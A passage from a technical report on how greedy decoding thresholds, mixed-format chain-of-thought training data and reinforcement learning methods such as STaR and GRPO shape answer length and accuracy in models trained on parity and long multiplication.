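A rule that did compare whole sequences could be biased against long answers. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, explains that each extra word multiplies the probability of a sentence by another probability and so lowers it. Translation programs often use beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step instead of only one. Keeping more of them brings the search closer to the most probable complete translation. However, Sountsov and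 Sarawagi (2016) report in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* that the bias towards short outputs gets worse as the search keeps more candidates. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reviews this work and cites a 2019 finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that the most probable translation was often the empty one.

In parity, the two kinds of rule happen to agree. For a given input, the full trace has probability p and each of the two short answers has probability (1 − p)/2, so the trace is the most probable sequence when p is above 1/3. The rules agree only because every token after the second is practically certain. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.99 at each of the last 48 steps, the trace would keep only 62% of its probability, and the threshold under a whole-sequence rule would rise to about 0.45. If the trace contained ten places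 where two wordings were equally common, each version would have only 1/1,024 of the trace's total probability, and a whole-sequence rule would choose one only if p were above 0.998. Neither change affects greedy decoding if it comes after the point where the formats diverge, because greedy decoding always picks a token with probability 0.99, and either of two tied wordings leads to a long trace.

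Dividing the logarithm of a sequence's probability by its length reduces the bias towards short outputs, but *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes this as only a heuristic. The most probable sequence can be very unusual. In the survey's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, so the most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, although a typical result has about 51. Greedy decoding would also produce 100 heads. Aboulalaâ similarly notes that if the most probable word has probability 0.45 at every step, sampling chooses it ten times in a row with probability $0.45^{10}$, or about 1 in 3,000. A model can therefore give a long greedy answer that it would almost never produce by sampling.

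When a model samples a long trace, a small chance of error at each step adds up. Under greedy decoding, that chance has no effect as long as the correct token stays the most probable. But greedy decoding also picks each token regardless of where the trace leads. At p = 0.25, it stops after $x_1$ even though continuing would always have produced the right answer.

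## Traces that skip steps, contain errors or differ in style

The threshold is one third if every long trace contains every step, has no errors and multiplies the bits in the same order. Worked solutions in real text skip steps, contain mistakes and reach the same result in different ways. Any of these can change the probability of the most likely trace token at the point where greedy decoding chooses between it and the end token, and so move the threshold.

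### Skipped steps

Tsilivis and colleagues added a third kind of training answer, a trace that leaves out every other running product. It goes from $x_1$ to $x_1x_2x_3$, then to $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$, and so on up to the full product. With 15 bits, this shortens the trace from 15 entries to 8.

Each step of a skipping trace multiplies the previous entry by two new input bits, which is harder to learn than multiplying by one. With 15 input bits, the model must find the right pair among 105, rather than the right bit among 15. Finding only one bit of the pair does not improve its predictions, just as finding only some of the bits does not help it predict the parity of all of them. This is consistent with Malach's result that the effort of learning grows exponentially with the number of bits per step.

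In one run, full traces and skipping traces each made up 10% of the data. Sampled accuracy started near 50%, jumped to 55% when the model learned the full traces, and later jumped to 60% when it learned the skipping ones. If p is the share of full traces and m the share of skipping traces, the two higher levels are (1 + p)/2 and (1 + p + m)/2. The model had learned only the full traces after 5,000 training steps, and it had learned both kinds by 50,000. The two kinds were equally common, so rarity doesn't explain the delay, although a skipping trace has only half as many reasoning steps to learn from.

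Greedy output stayed short in that run. The reason follows from the same counting as before. Let s = p + m be the share of all answers that show steps. Every trace begins with $x_1$, and so do half of the short answers, so after $x_1$ a calibrated model stops with probability

$$P(\text{stop} \mid x_1) = \frac{(1-s)/2}{s+(1-s)/2} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

The probability of the most likely continuation depends on the third input bit. A full trace continues with $x_1x_2$ and a skipping trace with $x_1x_2x_3$. If $x_3$ is +1, these are the same token, which has all the probability not assigned to the end token, 2s/(1 + s). If $x_3$ is −1, they are opposite tokens with probabilities 2p/(1 + s) and 2m/(1 + s), so greedy decoding continues the trace only if the larger of the two exceeds the end token's probability.

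| Full traces | Skipping traces | Stop | Best continuation, $x_3$ = +1 | Best continuation, $x_3$ = −1 | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | short |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.36 | trace only if $x_3$ = +1 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.48 | trace |

Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on the mixture in the last row. Its greedy answers became correct and medium-length, although full traces made up only 10% of the data. The calculation explains both the length and the accuracy. Wherever the two kinds of trace differ in the next token, the skipping traces are more common, so greedy decoding follows them to the end.

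The rare full traces still help, because they reduce the share of short answers. Greedy decoding produces a skipping trace on every input once m exceeds (1 − p)/3, which is 0.30 when p is 0.10. The model also has to learn the skipped steps first. Until then, it splits their probability evenly between +1 and −1, and with these shares the end token and $x_1x_2$ tie at 0.38.

The middle row is a prediction that neither of the two reported mixtures tests. A single model would write correct traces for half of the inputs and guess on the other half, which gives a greedy accuracy of 75%. With more than one kind of trace, the threshold can therefore differ between inputs.

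Tsilivis and colleagues' formula for the probability of stopping matches the one above only when $x_3$ is −1. They subtract the probabilities of both continuations from 1, but when $x_3$ is +1 the two continuations are the same token, so they subtract its probability twice. For the mixture with shares 0.10 and 0.35, their formula then gives −0.24, which can't be a probability. The error doesn't affect the experiment or their conclusion that partial traces can make greedy output long and correct when p is below one third.

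### Errors in the result and errors in the steps

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on data with two kinds of random errors. In one version, the program that generates the data flips only the final result, with probability η, in both long traces and short answers. The first two tokens of a long trace stay correct. Based on what the model can learn, a short answer was already equally likely to be +1 or −1, and random flips keep the odds even. The threshold therefore stays at one third.

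Sampled accuracy does fall, because a long trace now ends in the right result with probability 1 − η:

$$(1-\eta)\,p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{(1-2\eta)\,p+1}{2}.$$

Simulations with η = 0.1 and η = 0.2 confirmed both predictions. Above the threshold, greedy decoding should remove these errors. At p = 0.75 and η = 0.2, a sampled answer is right 72.5% of the time. But the correct result has probability 0.8 at the last position of a long trace, so greedy decoding always picks it.

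In the other version, the program can flip each entry of a long trace and computes the next entry from the flipped one. An error then carries through to the end unless a later error cancels it. The result is right when the number of flips is even, which has probability $(1+(1-2\eta)^d)/2$. With $d = 50$ bits and an error rate of $\eta = 10\%$ per step, the probability is 50.0007%, so a trace's result is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

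Errors of this kind do move the threshold, because they affect the first two tokens. Of all training answers, a share $p(1-\eta)^2$ are long traces whose first two entries are both correct, and (1 − p)/2 are short answers that begin with $x_1$. Greedy decoding continues after $x_1$ when the first share is larger, which means

$$p > \frac{1}{1+2(1-\eta)^2}.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues state that the threshold changes but give no formula, so this one is the report's own calculation.

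| Errors | Threshold | Long traces with the right result, 50 bits | Sampled accuracy, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 100% | 62.5% |
| result only, 10% | 0.333 | 90% | 60.0% |
| result only, 20% | 0.333 | 80% | 57.5% |
| every step, 1% | 0.338 | 68% | 54.6% |
| every step, 10% | 0.382 | 50% | 50.0% |

In the last row, the traces are useless as evidence about the parity, yet the threshold rises only from 0.33 to 0.38, because only two of the 50 entries compete with the end token. If the share of traces is above that threshold and the model has learned the noisy steps, it should also be right on every input under greedy decoding. The correct product has probability 0.9 at each step, so greedy decoding always picks it. This works because the errors are random and independent. If most solutions in the training data contained the same mistake at the same place, greedy decoding would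 reproduce it every time.

The simulations with errors at every step used η = 0.01 and η = 0.1 and test the formula only weakly. At η = 0.01, the predicted threshold is 0.338. The main parity experiments used p = 0.33 and p = 0.34 but nothing between them, so that grid cannot distinguish 0.338 from one third. At η = 0.1, the formula predicts a switch between p = 0.35 and p = 0.40, which the same grid could detect. But Tsilivis and colleagues report that pre-training at this noise level seemed to produce no correlation with the correct answer.

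The paper's accuracy formula predicts this result for sampled output. Greedy output, however, should be perfect above p = 0.38 if the model has learned the steps. If it also stayed at chance above that value, the model had not learned the noisy steps and the formula doesn't apply. Reinforcement learning could still make models trained at p = 0.25 with this much noise accurate, which suggests that they had learned at least some of the steps.

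### Correct traces that take different routes

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* studies data from several sources, or "thinkers", whose traces are all correct but go through different intermediate steps. In its experiments, transformers had to find the parity of a hidden set of 50, 75 or 90 bits in a 100-bit input. Training was slower when each trace went through the hidden bits in a random order, but the model still learned the task. Fifty bits have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible orders, so practically no order appeared twice in training, yet the model's greedy answers reached 100% accuracy. The number of examples needed to pass 95% accuracy grew almost in proportion to the size of the hidden set with random orders, but hardly depended on it when all traces used the same order.

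A simple algorithm in the paper shows why traces in random order are still informative. Wherever two neighbouring entries of a trace differ, the step between them multiplied by −1, so counting these places gives the number of −1s in the hidden set, whatever the order. Only the hidden bits are correlated with that count, each of them slightly, so the algorithm can identify the whole set from enough examples. For k hidden bits out of d, it needs a number of examples proportional to k log d, compared with log d when the order is fixed. If each step has an error rate of $\eta$, the random-order algorithm needs $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples, or about 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate. The paper also proves that no method can learn from random-order traces with far fewer examples.

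The experiments contained no short answers, so they don't show where the threshold would be, but the formula r/(q + r) from the previous section gives an estimate. If the long traces multiply all the bits in random order and an input contains about as many +1s as −1s, each entry of a trace is about equally likely to be +1 or −1 for the model. The most likely pair of opening tokens then covers only about a quarter of the long traces (q = 0.25), while half of the short answers still begin with the most likely first token (r = 0.5). This puts the threshold at two thirds, twice its value for a fixed order. It would be somewhat lower for inputs with a clear majority of one sign. Variety in correct solutions could therefore suppress long greedy answers much more than a 10% error rate per step does.

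In the worst case, mixing sources can eliminate the benefit of traces. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* proves this for a simple model that computes each next bit by checking whether a weighted sum of the preceding bits is at least zero. Such a rule is easy to learn from one source's traces. But if two sources each answer some of the questions, then under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the result better than chance by any fixed margin, even if it knows which source wrote each trace.

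The proof constructs the two sources so that one answers all the questions whose result is 0 and the other answers all those whose result is 1. Each source writes a trivial trace on exactly the questions it answers. Anyone who knew the result could write that trace without doing the computation, so the traces add nothing to the bare results, from which the task is hard to learn.

Even so, the learner can train a separate model on each source and have both write a trace for a new question. For nearly all questions, at least one of the two traces is valid, but no efficient method can reliably choose between them. A mixture-trained parity model below the threshold also produces the right trace among its samples, but that trace is easy to recognise by its length.

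A related theorem covers sources that answer questions at random and leave their traces unlabelled. Learning can again be intractable when the number of sources grows slowly with problem size. A fairly small set of traces from a single source would be enough, but no efficient filter can extract one in general. The researchers relate this to developers' common practice of filtering worked solutions for style and format as well as correctness. They also prove that learning becomes efficient again if the learner can choose, round by round, which questions to get traces for, provided each batch comes from one source.

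These are worst-case results, and the researchers acknowledge that critics often fault such results for not reflecting how hard problems are in practice. The parity experiments are a counterexample to general pessimism, because the model learned from an extremely large number of different orders without any filtering.

### A token that announces the length

Solutions also differ in how many steps they show, and the surrounding text often contains hints about the number. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, add an explicit hint about the number of steps to artificial data. The paper is mainly about how a model can learn to do in one step what it first did in many. In the relevant experiment, a transformer computes the sum of a list of numbers modulo n. The full trace lists the running total after each number. With n = 2, this is parity in another notation.

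The training data contained equal shares of answers of every length, from the total alone to the full trace. A special token before each answer gave the answer's length in tokens, counting the end token. This length token was part of the prompt, so the model was not trained to predict it, and the experimenters could choose its value at test time.

After training, the same model could give the total at once when the token specified the shortest answer, and write out every step when it specified the longest. For a list of 25 numbers, each length makes up 4% of the training examples. Without the token, a calibrated model would divide its probability among 25 formats, and greedy decoding would pick the next token with the highest total probability across them.

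The token prevents this because a calibrated model matches frequencies separately in each context. Full traces make up all the answers after the token for the longest answer and none of the answers after any other token. This splits one mixed distribution into 25, each with a single format, so the threshold no longer matters. The model still has to learn each format, but none has to outnumber the others.

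Hints in real text are less reliable than this token, and a weak one may not be enough to make greedy output long. Suppose that 5% of the answers to a parity-like task are long traces, and that some phrase in the prompt precedes 90% of the long traces and 10% of the short answers. Among 1,000 answers, the phrase precedes 45 long traces and 95 short answers. The share of long traces after the phrase is 32%, more than six times the overall share but just below one third, so greedy output stays short. If the phrase preceded only 5% of the short answers, the share would be 49% and greedy output would be long. A hint multiplies the ratio of long traces to short answers by the factor by which it is more common before long traces. At p = 0.05 that ratio is 1 to 19 and has to reach 1 to 2, so the phrase must be at least 9.5 times as common before long traces as before short answers.

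The experiment also differs from the two-format parity runs in that the model learned the direct answer. Transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on bare totals alone failed. The answers of intermediate length probably explain the model's success, since each length requires it to combine only slightly more steps at once than the next longer one. A similar experiment with a simple feed-forward network supports this explanation. The task was to compute the parity of 12 hidden bits out of 25, with 10% of the results wrong. The network failed when trained on the input bits alone, but succeeded when the training data also included varying numbers of the intermediate products as extra inputs, even though the test included none.

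The mixture also preserved the longer method. The researchers compared it with a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with full traces and removes the steps one by one until only the total is left. Models trained on the curriculum often did worse on inputs unlike those in training, such as lists with mostly large numbers. The mixture-trained model did better on such inputs when the length token made it write out the full trace.

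## Reinforcement learning on the parity models

A parity model trained below the threshold gives only short answers under greedy decoding, but a share p of its samples are still correct long traces. Reinforcement learning can make these traces more common. The model answers questions, a program rewards the correct answers, and training makes rewarded answers more probable. Developers call this stage post-training and call the earlier stage of next-token prediction pre-training.

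Tsilivis and colleagues used two rewards. The end-to-end reward is 1 if the last number before the end token is the parity, whatever comes before it, and 0 otherwise. The stricter chain-of-thought reward is 1 only if the whole answer is either a full trace with no errors or the correct short answer.

### STaR, REINFORCE and GRPO

The simplest of the three training methods is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *STaR*. In the parity experiments, one round works as follows:

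1. The model samples answers to new random inputs, 3,200 in total.
2. A program checks each answer and discards those with reward 0.
3. The model trains on the remaining answers for three passes, with ordinary next-token prediction.

The next round starts from the retrained model, whereas the original method went back to the pre-trained model before each retraining to avoid overfitting. The original method also gave the model a second attempt at problems it failed, with the correct answer as a hint.

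For parity, a more important difference is that Zelikman and colleagues generated answers greedily or at low temperature, and used worked examples in the prompt to elicit the long format. Without such examples, under greedy decoding, a parity model with p = 0.25 would always copy the first bit and stop. The filter would then keep only short answers, and retraining would make long traces even rarer. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore need sampling to find any long traces.

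Unlike STaR, which learns only from successes, the REINFORCE algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 can also learn from failures. It weights each sampled answer by its reward minus the average reward, so training makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward, and GRPO uses the group average instead. Tsilivis and colleagues used groups of four. If only one answer in a group is right, it gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the group has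 no effect.

### How filtering doubles the odds

Suppose a model with p = 0.25 samples 1,000 answers. The 250 long traces are all correct, and so are about 375 of the 750 short guesses. The filter keeps 625 answers, of which 250, or 40%, are long. If the model then matches the new proportions, as length calibration predicts, a single round of STaR takes it past the threshold of one third. In general, the new share of long traces is

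$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This is also the probability that a calibrated model continues after copying the first bit, because both calculations keep every long trace and half of the short answers.

The odds of a long trace, p/(1 − p), double each round because filtering removes half of the short answers and none of the long ones. At p = 0.05, the odds start at 1 to 19 and have to reach 1 to 2, which takes four rounds.

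| Rounds completed | Odds of a long trace | Share of long traces | Accuracy when sampled | Accuracy under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 0.095 | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 0.174 | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 0.296 | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 0.457 | 72.9% | 100% |

Sampled accuracy improves in every round, while greedy accuracy stays at chance for three rounds and then becomes perfect. In this idealised calculation, the model only changes how often it uses the format it has already learned, and it learns nothing new about parity.

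The factor of two is the ratio of the two formats' accuracies. If long traces are right with probability a and short answers with probability b, filtering multiplies the odds of a long trace by a/b. On a task with ten equally likely guesses, one round would multiply the odds by ten. If the model had learned both formats perfectly, the proportions wouldn't change.

### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of the paper proves this mechanism for the linear model of Theorem 1, trained by STaR with the chain-of-thought reward. For p below one third, it states that with high probability the share of long traces closely follows the recursion above. After a number of rounds proportional to at most log((1 − p)/p), greedy decoding writes the full correct trace on every input. Without any training error, the required number of rounds is the smallest n for which

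$$n > \log_2\frac{1-p}{2p}.$$

That is 6 rounds for p = 0.01 and only 19 for p = 0.000001.

The proof relies on the filtered answers again being a mixture of full traces and correct short answers, with a larger p. Each round is therefore equivalent to pre-training on that new mixture, and Theorem 1 applies again. A small error in one round's proportions can double in the next, so after n rounds the error can be about $2^n$ times the initial one. The theorem therefore requires the initial error to be at most a small multiple of p/(1 − p).

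The total number of training steps grows only polynomially with the number of bits d, provided that the share of long traces, p, is at least of the order of $1/d^k$ for some fixed k. Even $p = 2^{-50}$ would need only 49 rounds, but the pre-training data would contain about one long trace in every $10^{15}$ examples, so the model would have almost nothing to learn the steps from.

Tsilivis and colleagues call the theorem's step counts very pessimistic, partly because the proof restarts the weights from zero in every round. The theorem also covers only STaR, although they note that a similar analysis would work for a version of REINFORCE that rarely refreshes its samples.

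### Results with transformers

The transformers improved as the calculation predicts. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and answer length rose from 1 to 50. This took a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pre-training. All three methods worked at several sampling temperatures. REINFORCE and GRPO used only 64 answers per update, while STaR needed larger samples.

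Tsilivis and colleagues also compared how many examples were needed with and without reinforcement learning, for inputs of 6 to 12 bits. The advantage of adding reinforcement learning appeared to grow exponentially with the number of bits. This estimate is rough because they tested only twelve checkpoints per run and could use only one of the three runs at 12 bits.

The main exception was STaR at high temperature with the end-to-end reward, which trained unstably. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward and to STaR never penalising wrong answers. Parity makes the problem worse because a flawed trace often reaches the right answer by luck. If a high temperature causes a wrong sign in 5% of steps, a 50-step trace reaches the right answer only 50.3% of the time. STaR's filter then keeps long traces hardly more often than short guesses, and most of the long traces it keeps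 contain errors.

Zelikman and colleagues had described both parts of this problem. In their experiments, the model more often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning at higher temperatures, and training on these answers made it worse. They also warned that STaR works poorly on yes-or-no questions, where many bad explanations lead to the right answer by chance.

### How much pre-training is needed

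Reinforcement learning works only if the model has already learned the reasoning steps. With p = 0.1, all three methods succeeded at most temperatures after 20,000 pre-training steps. With p = 0.05, none succeeded reliably after 20,000 steps, but all succeeded more often after 50,000, at temperatures around 1.

The number of long traces used in pre-training fits this pattern. After 20,000 steps, the model has trained on about 512,000 of them at p = 0.1 but only 256,000 at p = 0.05. After 50,000 steps at p = 0.05, it has trained on 640,000.

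Starting GRPO too early can also fail at p = 0.25. In some of these runs, it made the answers longer without making them correct, so a developer who tracked only length could mistake such a run for a success.

Models pre-trained on traces with 10% errors per step could still recover with some combinations of method and temperature. These runs needed somewhat more examples and were less robust to high temperatures, even with the chain-of-thought reward. Tsilivis and colleagues do not explain the recovery.

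A calculation suggests why temperature matters. If the model reproduces the 10% error rate per step, only 0.5% of its 50-step traces are flawless at temperature 1. Short answers are correct half the time, so the chain-of-thought reward would make traces rarer. At temperature 0.5, the error rate falls to 1.2% per step and 54% of traces are flawless, slightly more than the 50% success rate of guessing. At temperature 0.25, 99% are flawless. Lower temperatures also make long traces rarer below the threshold, so the best temperature balances the two effects.

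### Length penalties

Long answers take more computing time, so developers often add a length penalty to the reward. Tsilivis and colleagues tested such a penalty on the 15-bit model trained on short answers and equal shares of full and skipping traces. They compared an early version, which had learned only the full traces, with a late version, which had learned both kinds.

Without a penalty, REINFORCE made both the early and late models accurate. The early model wrote almost only full traces, while the late model wrote a mixture of full and skipping traces, although skipping traces alone would have been enough.

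The penalty subtracted 0.4 times the answer's length divided by 15, the number of bits. The table gives the average rewards, ignoring the end token and assuming that the model is right half the time when it uses a format it hasn't learned.

| Answer | Length | Average reward, early model | Average reward, late model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Skipping trace | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
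| Short answer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With the penalty, the late model produced accurate, shorter answers. Training failed on the early model because, according to Tsilivis and colleagues, it had not yet learned the skipping traces.

The early model's full traces still have the highest average reward, so the penalty doesn't make guessing the best strategy. But when the model continues past the first token, it writes a full trace only about half the time and a faulty skipping trace otherwise. Continuing therefore earns an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.47 for stopping. Training may have suppressed both kinds of trace before it could favor full traces over skipping ones.

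Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested several ways of controlling length in larger models. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate length on both mathematics and programming tasks.

### When two kinds of answer both succeed

In the late model, full and skipping traces earn the same reward if there is no length penalty. The research group Geodesic analyses this kind of competition with a toy model, in a post on the forum LessWrong. A program chooses among three options, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. Each option has a score that determines its probability through the usual softmax formula. A step of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO, changes the score of option i in proportion to

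$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward. The two successful options exceed the average by the same amount, but the more probable one gets the larger increase. Its lead grows as long as the worse option has any probability left.

For example, suppose two successful options start at 30% and 20% of attempts, each with a reward of 1, and the remaining 50% of attempts fail with a reward of 0. By the time failures have fallen to about 1%, the option that started at 30% has reached 80% and the other is at 19%, even though both earn the same reward.

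STaR's filtering would leave the ratio between the two successful options at 3 to 2, because of 100 samples from the same starting point, it would keep 30 of one and 20 of the other. The growing lead therefore comes from the policy-gradient update and not from the reward alone.

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can decide which successful option dominates. When Geodesic started the two successful options with equal probabilities, runs ended with very different proportions of each, especially with small batches and high learning rates. The parity model that kept both kinds of trace had also started with equal shares of each.

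If the rewards are unequal, a common but slightly worse option can become more likely at first. In this model the best option always dominates eventually, but a training run may stop before that happens. Geodesic stresses that the toy model doesn't prove that large language models behave this way, although mathematics models pre-trained on several answer formats also tend to settle on one.

### Why answers grow longer

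Reinforcement learning often makes large models' answers longer too, and there are two main explanations. One is that harder problems need more computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't solve some problems unless it writes intermediate results and uses them in later steps. The other, which Tsilivis and colleagues emphasise, is that models learn long answers sooner than short ones. Long answers are then right more often, so rewarding correct answers makes long ones more common.

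The parity results show that being easier to learn is enough to make longer answers take over during training. Short answers fail on this task only because training doesn't find the right parameters. Answers can also stay longer than necessary. In the 15-bit experiment, the late model kept writing full traces after it had learned shorter ones that were just as accurate.

Parity can't show how much of the growth in large models' answer length has this cause. On a problem that needs written steps, long answers would also be right more often, and reinforcement learning would favour them in the same way, because the reward doesn't depend on why short answers fail. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need to use a task that a model could learn to answer directly, and test whether its answers still grew longer once it had learned to do so.

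Evidence from larger models suggests that the need for more reasoning only partly explains why answers get longer. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lengthened answers even on problems the model already solved every time. The paper's explanation is that training on hard problems makes words that introduce further reasoning more common in all of the model's answers.

Answers can also become shorter during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median length fell for two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Some of their early answers hit the token limit before reaching a result, so shorter answers may have been more likely to finish. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the same model's answers grew longer when it trained on two datasets together but collapsed in length when it trained on only one of them. The paper also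 notes that some training methods, including GRPO, have a length bias built into their loss function. An increase in answer length during training therefore does not prove that a task needs longer reasoning.

### A task that requires written steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task that is hard to compute without intermediate steps. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in arbitrary order, and names a starting point. The model must find the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no transformer of fixed depth can solve this reliably in one step for all chain lengths. A one-layer transformer can solve it by following the chain and writing out one point at a time.

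The reward depends only on the final point, so wandering back and forth along the right chain for a very long time would earn almost the same reward as walking straight to the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still leads to the direct walk, so rewarding correct results doesn't favour length for its own sake.

The proof shows that if a fixed share of the training questions start within a constant distance of the end of the chain, the model learns to step forward in a time that grows like $n^2$, and it can then also solve questions that start further away. The theorem also requires the remaining questions to start far from the end, but the researchers think this requirement is an artefact of the proof. If every question starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a time exponential in $n$.

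Easy questions matter because the model starts with only a slight preference for stepping forward. Suppose it has a 10% chance per step of jumping to a random place. A 5-step walk has a 59% chance of avoiding jumps, but a 100-step walk has only a 0.003% chance. After a jump, the walk is equally likely to end on either chain, so on long questions a small improvement in the steps has almost no effect on the reward.

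The parity models succeeded in post-training with only 50-bit questions and no easy ones. Pre-training had already taught them to carry out each step almost perfectly, so they only had to use the long format more often. Theorem 2 of Tsilivis and colleagues therefore requires enough long traces in pre-training, while the theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues assumes a weak initial skill and requires enough easy questions in post-training.

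Their proof concerns a one-layer linear transformer under idealised training, but their experiments with a language model gave similar results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on the hardest level, 15. It scored 52.9% after training only on that level and 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15. A mixture of only levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, but training only on very easy questions failed.

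Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove a related result for REINFORCE. Their model can already carry out any single operation, but has to learn which one to apply next. Beyond a critical problem length, the training signal from the final result shrinks exponentially with length, while supervised training on the intermediate steps still works. A mixture of lengths helps most when each length is only moderately greater than the one before, because progress at one length then makes the next learnable. Larger gaps cause long periods without visible improvement.

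This may also explain why reinforcement learning fails on parity models with too little pre-training. If the model still often gets steps wrong, a 50-step trace is right about half the time, just like a short guess, and the end-to-end reward gives almost no information about which steps to correct.

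## Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is computationally shallow, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated their experiment on long multiplication and school mathematics. They trained the multiplication models from scratch and used Meta's pre-trained Llama models for school mathematics.

### Long multiplication in two formats

The multiplication model is a full GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, roughly 150 times the size of the main parity model. It starts from random weights and learns to multiply two 4-, 5- or 7-digit numbers. For each digit length there are 808,000 different training examples, and the share with a long trace, p, is 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Training goes through these examples 15 times for 4 digits and 50 times for 5 and 7 digits, whereas the parity runs drew new examples at every step.

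The tests use 1,000 pairs of numbers that don't appear in the training data. The training data contains only 1% of the roughly 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so memorised products are of little use.

The long trace follows the method taught in school. It multiplies the first number by each digit of the second and keeps a running total. The table shows the paper's example, 2365 × 4347. (The paper's caption gives the second number as 4374, but the digits in the example encode 4347.)

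| Calculation | Digits in the training data |
|---|---|
| 2365 × 7 = 16,555 | 5 5 5 6 1 |
| 2365 × 40 = 94,600 | 0 0 6 4 9 0 |
| Running total: 111,155 | 5 5 1 1 1 1 |
| 2365 × 300 = 709,500 | 0 0 5 9 0 7 0 |
| Running total: 820,655 | 5 5 6 0 2 8 0 |
| 2365 × 4000 = 9,460,000 | 0 0 0 0 6 4 9 0 |
| Product: 10,280,655 | marker, then 5 5 6 0 8 2 0 1 |

The digits run from last to first, the order in which people do the calculation. Some numbers have an extra zero at the end as padding. Four hash signs mark the start of the product.

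An answer in the short format contains only the bottom row, which is the marker followed by the product. For 4 digits, a complete answer has 59 tokens in the long format and 13 in the short one. For 7 digits, the counts are 167 and 19.

### Accuracy under greedy decoding and sampling

When all the training answers are long traces (p = 1), the models quickly learn to multiply correctly. When p is small, accuracy under greedy decoding stays close to 0% throughout training. In some of these runs, however, sampled accuracy jumps to about p, for example to 25% when p = 0.25.

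The explanation is the same as for parity, except that guessing almost never works. The product of two n-digit numbers has up to 2n digits, so Tsilivis and colleagues put the chance of a correct random guess at $10^{-2n}$. If the long traces are always right, sampled accuracy is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 10^{-2n} \approx p.$$

The estimate for guessing is somewhat too low, because parts of a product are easy to predict. For example, the product of 2365 and 4347 must end in 5, since 5 × 7 = 35. But a model that always predicted three of the eight digits correctly and guessed the other five would still be right only once in 100,000 attempts.

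Multiplication therefore gives clearer evidence of a hidden skill than parity does. With parity, separating the correct traces from the lucky guesses takes some arithmetic. A multiplication model that answers new problems correctly in 25% of its samples must be able to multiply, yet the same model gets almost every problem wrong under greedy decoding.

The correct answer would also be easy to pick out from several samples if the wrong guesses differ from each other. Ten samples at p = 0.25 have a 76% chance of including at least two long traces, and two answers that agree on all eight digits would almost certainly be right.

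### Why the threshold is near one half

Tsilivis and colleagues report that the threshold for multiplication is close to 0.5, but they don't derive it. The marker probably explains this value, though that is an inference and not a result from the paper.

Every short answer begins with the marker, so a calibrated model gives the marker a probability of 1 − p as the first token. A long trace begins with the last digit of the first partial product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the model has only 100 digit combinations to learn. Once the model has learned them, it gives the correct first digit of the trace a probability of p. Greedy decoding then starts a trace when p is greater than 1 − p, or above one half. This is the general threshold r/(q + r) with q and r both equal to 1.

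The experiments support a threshold near one half but don't locate it precisely. Of the four values tested, only p = 0.5 is close to the threshold. Greedy output was unstable at that value, as it was in the parity runs close to their threshold, but a threshold slightly above or below one half could have produced the same instability.

Removing the marker would test the explanation. Both formats would then begin with the same digit, because the whole product ends in the same digit as the first partial product. They would usually diverge a digit or two later. If the model couldn't yet predict the digits of the product at that point, the threshold should fall below one half.

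### Reinforcement learning on the multiplication models

Tsilivis and colleagues continued training from several checkpoints with GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to the same question. The reward was 1 if the entire number after the marker was correct and 0 otherwise. With 5 digits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy rose rapidly from about 0% to about 100%, and the answers grew longer. Most other combinations of problem size and p gave similar results, as long as pre-training had taught the model something about the task.

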